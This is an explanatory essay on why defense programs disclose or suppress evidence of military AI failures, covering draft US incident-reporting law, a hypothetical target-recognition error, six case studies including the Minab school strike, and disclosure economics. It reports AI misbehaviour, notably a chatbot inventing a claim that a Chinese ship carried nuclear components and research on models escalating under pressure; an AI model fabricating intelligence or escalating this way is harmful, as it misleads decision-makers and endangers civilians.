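# Incentives to Disclose or Suppress Evidence of AI Misbehavior in Defense Programs

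## What is AI misbehavior in a defense program, and who gets to know of it?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to steer drones, pick out vehicles in video, rank possible targets and draft staff papers. Like other military equipment, these systems sometimes fail. Usually only a few operators or engineers know about a failure at first. It depends on them and their superiors whether the evidence stays with the unit or reaches the office that bought the system, the legislature or the public.

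AI misbehavior means an AI system doing harm its users did not intend, acting outside its approved limits, or performing materially worse than its makers or buyers claimed, whatever the cause. The term does not imply intent by the system, so a model that confuses two kinds of truck often enough to matter is misbehaving. Most of what outsiders know about such failures and the rules for reporting them concerns the United States and its Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War).

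### The kinds of military AI

Some weapons have autonomous functions. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A drone that circles until it recognizes a radar and then dives on it would qualify. Failures of these weapons tend to be physical, such as a crash or a strike on the wrong object, so people nearby can see them.

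Other software sifts images and reports and recommends what to strike, but a person decides. Section 1524 of the annual defense policy bill, as the House Armed Services Committee reported it on June 15, would make the Pentagon update its policies for autonomous weapons and, as a separate category, for systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force (*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026, copy from the tracking site Bill Sponsor). The second category includes tools for developing targets and for matching munitions to them. A bad recommendation leaves less evidence than a crash, because it is recorded as a human decision if the person accepts it and may not be recorded at all if the person rejects it.

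General-purpose models, the kind behind commercial chatbots, are the newest AI systems in defense programs. In 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies, then planned to give a tool named GenAI.mil to millions of service members, civilian employees and contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). In May 2026, eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, agreed to put their models on classified networks (DefenseScoop, 2026, *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic*). The approval covers networks that handle secret data, known as Impact Level 6, and those that hold the most sensitive classified information, for which Impact Level 7 is a not quite official name (Breaking Defense, 2026). The Pentagon's stated purposes include helping combat personnel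 make decisions, so a general-purpose model can end up recommending targets even if no one bought it for that.

A model's errors are hard to see. A wrong sentence in a summary looks much like a right one, and few readers check. Some faults are tendencies that no single answer reveals. For example, Vincent points to research suggesting that models in the role of military decision-maker lean toward rapid escalation under time pressure. Replacing models quickly also makes errors harder to spot. Section 1523 of the June bill would set the goal of putting models on department-wide platforms within 30 days of their public release, and at that pace users may have switched to a newer model before a pattern of errors in the old one becomes clear.

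### Incident, near miss and vulnerability

An incident is an event in which AI misbehavior occurred, in testing or in use. A near miss is an incident that did no serious harm but foreseeably could have. An invented case shows how much these definitions leave open to interpretation.

Suppose a drone films the training area during a brigade exercise, and a target-recognition model draws a labeled box around each vehicle in the video. The model labels eleven of fourteen parked buses as missile launchers. The sergeant at the screen sees that they are buses, deletes the labels and carries on, and nobody fires or is harmed.

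Is that an incident? The closest thing to an official American answer is section 1501 of a subcommittee draft from May 2026, in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The drafters define a "covered AI incident" as an event that meets any one of four conditions:

- The system "causes unintended operational, safety, or security harm." A few wasted minutes at a screen would be a thin sort of operational harm. The drafters left "harm" undefined, so the sergeant could argue the point, but would probably lose.
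- The system "operates outside approved safety, legal, or mission guardrails." This turns on paperwork older than the exercise. If the approval set a ceiling on false alarms, or confined the model to open desert, the buses may breach it. If nobody wrote such a limit down, the model misread the buses inside its guardrails.
- The system "materially degrades mission performance or reliability in a real-world or operationally representative environment." An exercise may well be representative, which favors recording the event. The contractor will have replies ready, though: the buses stood in rows that no enemy would use, or eleven errors among several hundred labels are not material.
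- The system operates in a way that, "under reasonably foreseeable circumstances," could have led to significant unintended harm. This is the near miss in all but name, and the buses fit it best. Buses carry civilians, and a tired crew under fire may not look twice.

Someone can get around even the last condition by arguing that the crew always checks the video, so harm was never foreseeable. The more an official trusts that human check, the fewer events they will count as near misses to report.

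A vulnerability is a lasting weakness, not a single event. The drafters define a "covered AI vulnerability" as an exploitable weakness or systemic issue that could materially affect a mission, compromise the system, create a safety risk or lead to unintended behavior. If engineers traced the afternoon's errors to the model mistaking roof racks for launch rails, they would have found a vulnerability. An enemy who learned of it could fit racks to ordinary trucks to draw fire onto them. The same eleven labels would then yield both an incident and a vulnerability. An enemy would gain little from knowing only that the incident occurred, but could gain a lot from the details of the vulnerability.

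The law firm Wiley Rein (2026), in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*, calls these definitions "incredibly broad." They are broad as written, but much of their breadth in practice depends on how someone close to the event first interprets words such as "materially" and "reasonably foreseeable."

The June version of the bill, where the provision became section 1502, has six conditions. The new ones cover systems that ignore an operator's command to disengage and systems that raise concerns about "system control and autonomy." The guardrails condition now also covers "authorized parameters." These changes make little difference to the buses, and the bill is not yet law. The House passed its version, including the reporting program, on July 22, according to the trade publication MeriTalk, while the Senate stalled on its own. On December 3, Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) reported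 in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* that Senate leaders were preparing to attach the defense bill to a year-end spending package. As of June, according to Wiley Rein, no federal program comprehensively tracked AI incidents.

### Machine failure or operator error

If the sergeant is instead busy and accepts the model's label, an umpire scores a simulated strike on a bus. Both the model and the sergeant were wrong. The screen may also have hidden the model's confidence score, or the training course may have taught crews to trust any label with a green border. An investigator could truthfully write "model error," "operator failed to verify," "poor display" or "inadequate training."

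The choice matters because the draft's definition covers only events in which the AI system itself causes the harm, leaves its guardrails or degrades the mission. Once someone records the cause as "operator failed to verify," an official can reasonably conclude that no AI incident took place. The event then becomes a training matter, crews receive a reminder, and the same model goes to the next brigade. Existing accident rules don't cover it either, because the services grade mishaps by deaths, injuries and the cost of damage, and the simulated strike caused none of these.

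Investigators may be inclined to blame a person rather than the model. Section 1524 of the June bill would require the Pentagon to preserve human command responsibility and have procedures to identify the commanders or operators who authorize, supervise and end a use of force. This is sound for discipline and law, since a machine cannot stand trial. But it would also mean that every investigation starts with a named person, while establishing a fault in the model takes logs, engineers and the contractor's help.

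The committee seems to have noticed part of the problem. Its June text adds failures "arising from human-machine teaming" to the purposes of the reporting program, and section 1524 calls for training in "calibrated reliance," which means trusting the software as much as it deserves. The definition of an incident, however, still does not mention the human operators. It is safer to record an event before arguing about its cause, because an investigator can relabel an entry later but cannot examine an event that nobody recorded. The current definition does have a reasonable defense, which is that operators make plain mistakes, and a register full of them would make it harder to find the faults that engineers can fix.

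### Who hears about the buses

The sergeant is the first to know, and can tell a superior, the exercise staff or the contractor's technician. Federal law also protects service members who take concerns to Congress or an inspector general, though classified details may go only to people cleared to hear them. Reporting takes an hour and raises doubts about whether the sergeant set the equipment up properly, and the unit may lose a tool it likes. But the same unit may one day go to war with this model, which is a strong reason to report the problem if the sergeant believes that doing so would get it fixed before their next posting.

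If the report goes up, it reaches the program office, the military team that buys and manages the system and is responsible for its cost, schedule and performance. The office can order a repair, alert the testers and inform its superiors. A documented fault gives the office leverage with the contractor and protects it if something worse happens later. But it also threatens the schedule on which superiors judge the office, and may help a rival program argue for funding.

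The contractor often knows more than its customer, because it holds the training data and sometimes the logs. It may tell the program office, but contract terms and secrecy rules usually keep it from telling outsiders. Admitting a fault early can keep the repair cheap and earn some trust, but it can also lose the contractor its next order. Wiley Rein expects that broad reporting duties could make contractors more hesitant to show the government unfinished models, which would delay the discovery of faults until a more expensive stage.

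A separate Senate bill from Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would require some of this. According to Vincent, companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more would have to report material vulnerabilities and worrying model behavior to the Pentagon within seven days. The seven days start when the company finds that the issue is material, which gives the company considerable control over the deadline. A small firm that sells one target-recognition model would probably fall below the $100 million threshold.

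Testers have the least to fear from bad news, since finding faults is their job. In operational testing, typical users operate a system in realistic conditions. The Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees those trials and reports on them to Congress. But a brigade exercise is not a formal test, so unless the unit or the program office passes the video on, the testers may run their own trial on a range with no buses.

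If the matter reaches senior officials at all, it is as a line in a briefing. They can see patterns that nobody below them can, such as the same fault in three programs, and they have the most freedom to inform Congress or the public. They have also staked their reputations on adopting AI quickly. Breaking Defense presents the classified-network deals as the latest expansion of Secretary Pete Hegseth's push to bring in commercial AI. A series of reported failures would embarrass these officials, but they would be more embarrassed if a failure came out later and they had already known about it.

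Legislators mostly learn of incidents from what the Pentagon sends them. Under the House bill, the defense committees would receive a yearly report, which may have a classified annex, with incident counts, trends and corrective actions. The model's mistake about the buses would be counted as one incident in the total. The June version would also require descriptions of individual incidents, but only those that kill or injure American service members. If the mistake led to a strike on a real bus full of civilians, the bill would not require the Pentagon to describe it in the annual report.

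Congress already gets some notice of risk. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, section 1061 of the previous year's act requires the Pentagon to tell the committees when it waives Directive 3000.09, describe the weapon and give its reasons. But members may still not learn of a failure that happens under the waiver. They can ask for more. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), addressed what the department tells Congress and the public about how it uses the new models. The June bill would also require a report on the civilian-harm investigation into Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School, the Iranian school hit in a strike in 2026. A member who presses for information gains a reputation for oversight but risks a quarrel with the department or with an employer back home.

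The public is the last to find out. The House bill would require the annual report to be unclassified, except for the annex, but would not require anyone to publish it. Citizens will therefore learn about the buses only if an official releases the information, a legislator raises it publicly, a records request succeeds or someone leaks it. Foreign intelligence services also read whatever is made public, which is the best reason for withholding some of it.

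### Secrecy, suppression and failure to notice

From outside, three very different situations look the same, because in each of them nobody has heard about the buses.

In lawful secrecy, the program office classifies the detail about roof racks because an enemy could use it, but gives the full account to testers, superiors and cleared committee staff. Unclassified material can also be lawfully withheld from the public, as controlled unclassified information or as a company's trade secret. Suppression means withholding, destroying, softening or deliberately not collecting evidence for reasons other than security. A major who cuts the buses from the exercise report because a funding decision is two weeks away is suppressing evidence. Classifying the evidence would not change that, because Executive Order 13526 (2009) forbids classifying information to conceal error or prevent embarrassment.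 Evidence can also simply go unnoticed, as when the sergeant deletes the labels, the software keeps no log of deletions, and nobody counts them.

Asking who was not told helps to distinguish secrecy from suppression. An enemy could use the roof-rack detail, which justifies keeping it from newspapers but not from a cleared tester. It also helps to separate the fact of a failure from its mechanism, since a program can often admit that its model misidentified civilian vehicles without explaining how to reproduce the error. These signs are not conclusive. Sometimes even the fact of a failure is sensitive, for instance when it would reveal that a unit depends on the system.

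Suppression and failure to notice are harder to separate, because a decision not to look leaves little evidence. A program office may leave out the deletion log to save money or to avoid having the numbers, and its budget would look the same either way. Understaffing raises the same problem on a larger scale. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports a finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, that the office the Pentagon chose in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026. An office that short of people will miss failures even if nobody decides to hide them, and the staffing figure isn't evidence of whether anyone wanted it understaffed.

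## How did the military AI failures we know of become public?

Six cases from 1988 to 2026 show the usual ways these failures become public. In three of them, people died where others could see it, and the dispute was about the cause. The other three became public because an insider talked to journalists or gave them documents.

### Two failures from before modern AI

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and could guide missiles to them with little human help. O'Connor (2026) notes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that this automation involved virtually no AI. But the crew was in much the same position as one using a target-recognition model today, because it acted in a hurry on information a computer had assembled.

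The Pentagon first announced that the Vincennes had downed an Iranian F-14 fighter. Within hours Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, conceded that the aircraft was an airliner, but told reporters that it had been outside the commercial air corridor and descending toward the ship at high speed. But Aegis had recorded the radar tracks, and a team under Rear Admiral William Fogarty found from the tapes that the airliner had been inside the corridor, climbing, and transmitting a civilian identification code. The Pentagon published a censored version of Fogarty's report on August 19, less than seven weeks after the shootdown. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that a crew under great stress had misread correct data.

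The Pentagon's claim that the Vincennes had been in international waters also stood for four years. Crowe acknowledged that the ship had been in Iranian waters only in 1992, when Newsweek and ABC News investigated. The Navy had records of both the ship's position and the airliner's, so the records corrected the public account only where officials chose to publish them.

Patriot batteries, which the US Army uses against missiles and aircraft, shot down two friendly jets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. One battery hit a British Tornado on March 23, killing its crew of two, and another hit a US Navy F/A-18 on April 2, killing the pilot. Between those dates, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot after mistaking the radar locked on to the jet for an enemy's. Officials said within about a day that a Patriot might have hit the Tornado, which was much more candid than the Pentagon had been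 in 1988.

The reasons for the Tornado shootdown took longer to become public. In May 2004, Britain's Ministry of Defence published its inquiry's findings. The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile because of the way it was flying, and the electronic identification that should have caught the mistake did not work. In January 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, released a short unclassified summary of its own review. The panel reported that Patriot crews ran their batteries in a largely automatic mode and had been trained to trust the software. Identification of friendly aircraft had gone badly in many earlier exercises, and the advisers wrote that they were puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. People inside the Army had therefore known about the weakness for some time, but it became widely known only after three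 people had died.

### Officers, a memo and test failures

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. The officers said Lavender scored residents of Gaza by how closely their data resembled that of known militants, and marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects early in the war that began in October 2023. They said the army checked several hundred names, found the software wrong in about one case in ten, and then let units treat its output almost as an order. One officer described spending about twenty seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

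The army replied that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The two accounts of the software may be closer than they sound, since a database can hold scores, but the accounts of the checking contradict each other. In 2023 the head of AI work at the army's signals-intelligence unit told an audience at Tel Aviv University about a machine-learning tool that found new suspects from known ones, which favors the officers' account. The talk does not establish the error rate or the twenty-second checks, and the army has not published test results or strike records that would. If the officers are right, commanders knew the error rate within weeks and accepted it, so the public learned six months later about a decision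 as much as a malfunction.

Nobody had been hurt when weaknesses in the US Army's new command network, Next Generation Command and Control, became public. The network is meant to connect soldiers, sensors and commanders and to feed their data to AI tools. Anduril, a maker of autonomous weapons, leads the team building a prototype, with partners including Microsoft and the data-analysis company Palantir. On September 5, 2025, the Army's chief technology officer, Gabriele Chiulli, wrote an internal memo that rated the prototype "very high risk." The Army could not control which users saw which data, see what they did with it or verify that the software was secure.

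The memo reached the press about four weeks later. Anduril called it an outdated snapshot, Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform, and Army officials said they had already dealt with the problems. These replies may well be accurate. Chiulli found a vulnerability before anyone used the network in combat and reported it in writing to people who could fix it, which is how internal reporting should work. Keeping such a memo from the public is also defensible while the vulnerabilities remain unfixed. But the Army has not published evidence showing when, or whether, engineers fixed each one.

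In late November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported on setbacks at Anduril, including two in tests. During a Navy exercise off California in May, more than a dozen drone boats running the company's software failed, and sailors warned afterward of safety violations and possible loss of life. In August a test of Anvil, an interceptor that rams hostile drones, started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. Anduril responded that it tests fast, fails often and learns from its failures, and that the incidents did not indicate any fundamental flaw.

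That defense is only partly convincing for the boats. A dozen failures in one exercise look more like a common fault than bad luck, although exercises are meant to find such faults. The fire may have had nothing to do with AI. To judge the company's reply, an outsider would need to know how many comparable tests went well and what the engineers changed afterward, but neither Anduril nor the Navy has published a full record of this.

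### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the opening day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab while children were in class. Some early counts put the dead at 175 or more. The local prosecutor's final count was 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). According to an Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) in July, nobody had yet established the number of munitions or a full list of the dead.

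The school building was once part of the neighboring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) puts the school less than 100 yards from the base. Between 2013 and 2016, the Iranians fenced the school off. According to the legal analysis site Just Security, they also took down watchtowers, opened three public entrances, painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies target data to American commands, kept listing the building as part of the base.

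Planners at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, used the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform made by Palantir. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. Maven also suggests which unit should strike a target, from what direction and with what munition. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, was used alongside Maven, though Anthropic's chief executive said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude played in this strike. O'Connor reports that the campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours and 13,000 in its first month.

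Iranian media showed the ruined school the day it was hit. In March, President Trump said Iran was responsible, although video had already shown a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have. On March 10, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth alleged that Iran was using schools to launch attacks, according to a Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Pentagon officially said it was investigating.

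Officials later told Bloomberg that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school. Reuters (2026) reported on March 5, five days after the strike, that an internal inquiry had found American forces likely responsible. By March 11 several outlets had reported the preliminary finding, along with the explanation that Central Command had used outdated target data. Their sources were unnamed, and the source for OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) was not authorized to speak publicly. Journalists at The New York Times (2026) had also assembled satellite images, social media posts and verified videos that suggested American forces were responsible.

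Trump's account kept changing. By June he was saying that mistakes happen in war and that nobody had done it on purpose. Later that month he said he had not read the Pentagon's report and did not think the missile was American.

Video could not show what part AI played in the Iran school strike, and officials' accounts of it changed. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed ordinary human failings. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported the same from its own sources. On September 18, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased internal review had listed overreliance on AI as one of three main failures, alongside bad intelligence and outdated satellite imagery.

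*Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg's account. Someone entered the Minab site, still cataloged as a Revolutionary Guard facility, into Maven with other candidate targets, and Maven returned it as a recommended target for the first day. Work on target lists that had once taken hours took minutes. Some users at Central Command expected Maven to flag old records or contradictions in the intelligence, but Bloomberg could not establish why.

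The accounts from March and September are compatible if the software did what its designers intended and people trusted it to do more. Whether that counts as AI misbehavior depends on what those users were told. If they were told in a training course or sales presentation that Maven would catch stale records, it performed materially worse than claimed. If they only assumed it would, the software did not fall short of any claim, and the fault lay with them and whoever trained them. Training materials and Maven's logs might settle the question, but the Pentagon and its contractor hold them.

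Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of Maven's inputs. After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said these features had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that such a check was technically possible, but not that Palantir had promised one before February.

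The only widely circulated accuracy figures for Maven are Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeated. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and less than 30 percent of the time in conditions such as bad weather. These figures don't help much with Minab because they are old and measure image recognition, while the problem there was a database entry that nobody had corrected.

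An analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, and the note never reached the people who planned the strike. The Decoder adds that the Defense Intelligence Agency was late moving to a newer database and did not directly address the delay when Bloomberg asked. Three sources told CNN that senior officers ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The demand for an overwhelming first day also left less time for checks.

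Bloomberg's sources said that the Pentagon's teams for limiting civilian harm had shrunk by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's own team had gone from ten people to one. None of them reviewed the Minab site before the launch. With so many causes, headlines that blame the AI alone and headlines that clear it both deserve caution. A planner who checks every target by hand may catch a bad record, but is less likely to look for one if the software seems to have checked already.

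O'Connor reported that the Pentagon had still not published its findings as of November 26, almost nine months after the strike. The delay is hard to attribute to an unfinished investigation. Lawmakers say that the general in charge submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has held it since, according to a CNN story in Egypt Independent (2026). In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress that the work was "coming to an end," as Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported, and promised to make the findings public.

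Members of Congress have kept asking questions. More than 120 House Democrats wrote to Hegseth in March about the role of Maven and other AI tools, and the Pentagon has not answered publicly. In July the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) asked how analysts can report concerns about a target, why the school stayed on the list after the warning, and who still had to sign off on the report, with answers due by August 14. According to Crust News, a small outlet openly hostile to the administration, Bloomberg reported on October 15 that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the November 3 midterm elections at the earliest.

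If Bloomberg's sources are right about that instruction, it was suppression, since an election date is not a security reason. In September the Pentagon said the incident was still under investigation. Some delay could be innocent, because lawyers have to review such a report, the war is still going on, and parts of the targeting process are properly secret. But those reasons don't explain why the Pentagon could not by now confirm that the missile was American, since Iran has the wreckage and would gain nothing from the confirmation.

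Some evidence may never have existed. The Defense Intelligence Agency would normally produce a detailed damage analysis after a strike, but CNN reported in July, in a story carried by KEYT, that nobody had ordered one for Minab. One official said that Central Command had "locked down" the investigation. According to the same story, the agency had earlier assessed strikes on Iranian nuclear sites without waiting for a request, and its findings undercut Trump's description of the damage. The White House and Hegseth were angry, and the agency's director, Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. Officers who remember that episode would have had a reason not to request a Minab analysis, though CNN's sources do not establish that this is why nobody did.

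### The six cases compared

| Case | What failed | Who knew first | How the public learned, and how long it took | First official account | Still not public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Crew took a climbing airliner for an attacking fighter, despite correct Aegis data | The crew and nearby ships | Loss of the airliner: same day. Recorded data: under seven weeks. Ship's true position: four years | An F-14; then an airliner descending outside its corridor | Passages cut from the report published in 1988, unless released since |
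| Patriot, 2003 | Software mistook a jet for a missile; identification failed | Army personnel, from earlier exercises | Loss of the Tornado: about a day. Causes: May 2004 to January 2005 | A Patriot may have hit the Tornado | The classified parts of the advisers' review |
| Lavender, from 2023 | By officers' accounts, about one name in ten was wrong and checks were cursory | Intelligence officers and commanders | Anonymous officers spoke to journalists: about six months | Not an AI system that identifies militants, only a database | Test results and strike records |
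| Army command network, 2025 | Weak control over users, data and software security | The Army's technology staff | Leaked memo: about four weeks | Already dealt with | Evidence of the repairs |
| Anduril tests, 2025 | Drone boats failed; an interceptor test started a fire | Sailors, testers and the company | Press investigation: about six months for the boats, three for the fire | The company: normal in development | Full test records |
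| Minab, 2026 | Old data, old imagery and too much trust in Maven | One analyst, in 2019; some Pentagon staff, within hours of the strike | The strike: same day. US responsibility: five days, by leak. AI's role: over six months, by leak | Trump: Iran did it. Pentagon: under investigation | The whole investigation report |

When people die in the open, the event becomes public at once, but the cause emerges slowly, if at all. Any role AI played is part of that cause. Satellite pictures can show that a building was a school, but not what a planner saw on a screen or believed the software had checked. Logs, display recordings and interviews can show this, and the military controls all of them. The Vincennes inquiry had tapes to work from, and the Pentagon decided to publish much of what was on them before the summer was over.

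The first official account of the Vincennes case was false, as was Trump's account of Minab. The first official account of the Tornado case was roughly right. Outsiders still cannot tell whether the official accounts of Lavender, the Army network and Anduril are accurate. This record doesn't support the view that armed forces always lie about failed machines, but it does suggest giving little weight to what officials say in the first days, partly because early battlefield reports are often wrong even when everyone is honest.

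### Why the cases cannot show how much stays hidden

All six cases became known because there were bodies, papers or insiders willing to talk, regardless of how serious the failures were or how common such failures are. A failure with none of these stays unknown. Researchers call this a selection problem, because the way cases come to notice determines which ones are collected, so treating the collection as typical is misleading.

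The number of publicly known AI failures that killed nobody does not show how many have occurred. Suppose, for illustration, that outsiders have heard of three. There were about six in total if half of such failures become public, but about three hundred if only one in a hundred does. The three known cases would look the same either way, and learning of a fourth or fifth would not reveal the total. Estimating the total requires knowing what fraction becomes public, which requires an internal count.

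Some of the failures that remain hidden may resemble a near miss from the same war. In September 2026 CNN reported that a false intelligence report, produced with the help of AI, had almost led American forces to intercept and board a Chinese ship in the Middle East (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*). According to Torpey, a special operations analyst had used a chatbot, which invented the claim that the ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. Boarding it might have caused a crisis between two nuclear powers. Without CNN's sources, outsiders would have had nothing to find, since nobody died, there was no wreck to film, and the ship's crew may never have known.

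The public evidence available also depends on where a strike happens. The school in Minab had a website and appeared on Google Maps, and commercial satellites had photographed it for years. Few strike sites in remote areas are so well documented. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), written for the monitoring group Airwars, examined the early use of military AI in Somalia. Civilian harm rose when American forces introduced AI into their targeting there, and Shabibi found no evidence that the technology had reduced it. Such studies can reveal patterns that no single strike would show, but they cannot easily distinguish a software error from a change in orders or in the enemy's behavior, so the timing of the increase does not prove that AI caused it.

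The selection of cases also makes the armed forces look worse. If a program office finds a fault, tells its testers and cleared legislators, and has it repaired, the press usually doesn't report it. Chiulli's memo looks like an example of this honesty, and the public knows of it only because somebody leaked it. There are therefore more failures than the known cases suggest, and a smaller share of them end in scandal. We can't tell from the known cases what share of the hidden failures are lawful secrets, what share officials suppressed, and what share nobody noticed.

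The best evidence so far on undisclosed failures concerns air strikes in general and has little to do with AI. In December 2021 The New York Times began publishing more than 1,300 internal Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018. The reporter Azmat Khan had started requesting them in 2017 under the US Freedom of Information Act, and the newspaper had to sue. Until then the military had published only a handful of the assessments, and its regular public summaries mostly gave each case a line or two.

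The files showed how the mistakes had happened. In Ramadi, Iraq, American forces struck a building in 2015 after seeing a man drag an "unknown heavy object" into it. A reviewer who rewatched the video concluded that the object was a child. In Tokhar, Syria, special operations forces reported in 2016 that they had killed 85 fighters. The Times found that they had bombed houses where villagers were sheltering and that more than 120 civilians had died. The military publicly acknowledged at most 24 civilian deaths. None of the assessments included a finding of wrongdoing or a disciplinary action. Together, the assessments describe recurring faults, such as poor video, misread behavior and mistaken identity, that readers could not have identified from the official summaries.

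Many public statements in those years, even when not false, were too short to learn from. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, recalls that the United States called its 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people, a "tragic incident," and its August 2021 strike there, which killed ten civilians, a "tragic mistake." The chairman of the Joint Chiefs had at first described the 2021 strike as righteous. The United States admitted the mistake less than three weeks after the strike, once journalists had reconstructed it from security-camera footage and interviews. That strike took place in Kabul while the world's press was watching, unlike most of the strikes in the Times's files.

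The gap between files and statements may not be as wide for AI. Many of the assessments of civilian deaths exist because outside groups pressed the military with names and places. Nobody outside is asking about a model that mislabels vehicles in an exercise, so there may be no file on it. Even the 1,300 assessments were incomplete. Khan and colleagues visited dozens of strike sites and found deaths that the military's reviewers had missed or dismissed, sometimes without speaking to anyone who was there.

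Discussing the war in Iran, Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that a military cannot tell whether its tools make things better or worse if it does not assess the effects of operations involving AI. Fewer than 20 people remain on the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, so a reporter who sues for the equivalent files in a few years may find far fewer of them.

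## When does theory predict that a program will reveal its own failures?

The known cases cannot show how often programs hide their failures. Economists have instead asked when someone who holds evidence about quality would gain by releasing it. In 1981 they concluded that the holder would almost always gain, and much of the work since then explains why people so often keep quiet anyway. Nearly all of this work concerns sellers of consumer goods and managers of companies, so it needs some adjustment before it can be applied to weapons programs.

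### Why silence should be bad news

Suppose four program offices have each tested a target-recognition model in the field. The models identified vehicles correctly 90, 70, 50 and 30 percent of the time. A congressional committee will divide funding among the programs according to model quality. It knows the four scores but not which program earned which. Each office can publish its score or withhold it, but it cannot lie.

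If all four offices stay silent, the committee can only assume that each program is average, at 60 percent. The office with the 90 percent model is better off publishing, so it does. The three silent programs now average 50 percent, which leads the office at 70 percent to publish as well. The remaining two average 40 percent, so the office at 50 percent also publishes. The committee can then work out that the last silent program is at 30 percent, and its office gains nothing by staying silent.

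Economists use the term unraveling for the process by which buyers' skepticism pushes sellers to disclose what they know. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, proved that this happens even when the seller is a monopolist whose customers have never tried the product, and Paul Milgrom published a similar result the same year. In one of Grossman's examples, a seller offers boxes that might hold anything from zero to 100 apples. If the seller promises at least six apples, a sensible customer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. By the same reasoning, if a contractor advertises "over 50 percent accuracy", a buyer should assume that the accuracy is barely more than 50 percent.

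The argument depends on several conditions:

- Each office has evidence, and the committee knows that it has.
- The committee can check whatever an office publishes, so lying does not pay.
- Publishing costs nothing.
- The evidence already exists, so no office has to decide whether to collect it.
- The committee is as suspicious of silence as it should be.
- Every rise in the committee's estimate brings the office some gain.

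Defense programs break each of these conditions at least some of the time.

### When there may be nothing to reveal

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, tried to explain why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without hurting the business. One of his explanations is that shareholders can't be sure the manager has a forecast, so they can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has nothing to report.

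In a simple example, program quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.5. Each program has a probability p of holding evidence it could release. The committee knows p, but not which programs have evidence. It estimates the quality of a silent program as t. A program with evidence publishes it if the program's quality is above t and stays silent if its quality is below t.

For the committee's estimate to be right, t has to equal the true average quality of the silent programs. Some of them, a fraction 1−p of all programs, have no evidence, and their average quality is 1/2. Others, a fraction p × t of all programs, have evidence but fall below the threshold, and their average quality is t/2. Averaging the two groups by size gives:

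t = [(1−p) × 1/2 + pt × t/2] / [(1−p) + pt]

Multiplying out turns this into pt² + 2(1−p)t − (1−p) = 0, and the positive solution is:

t = (√(1−p) − (1−p)) / p

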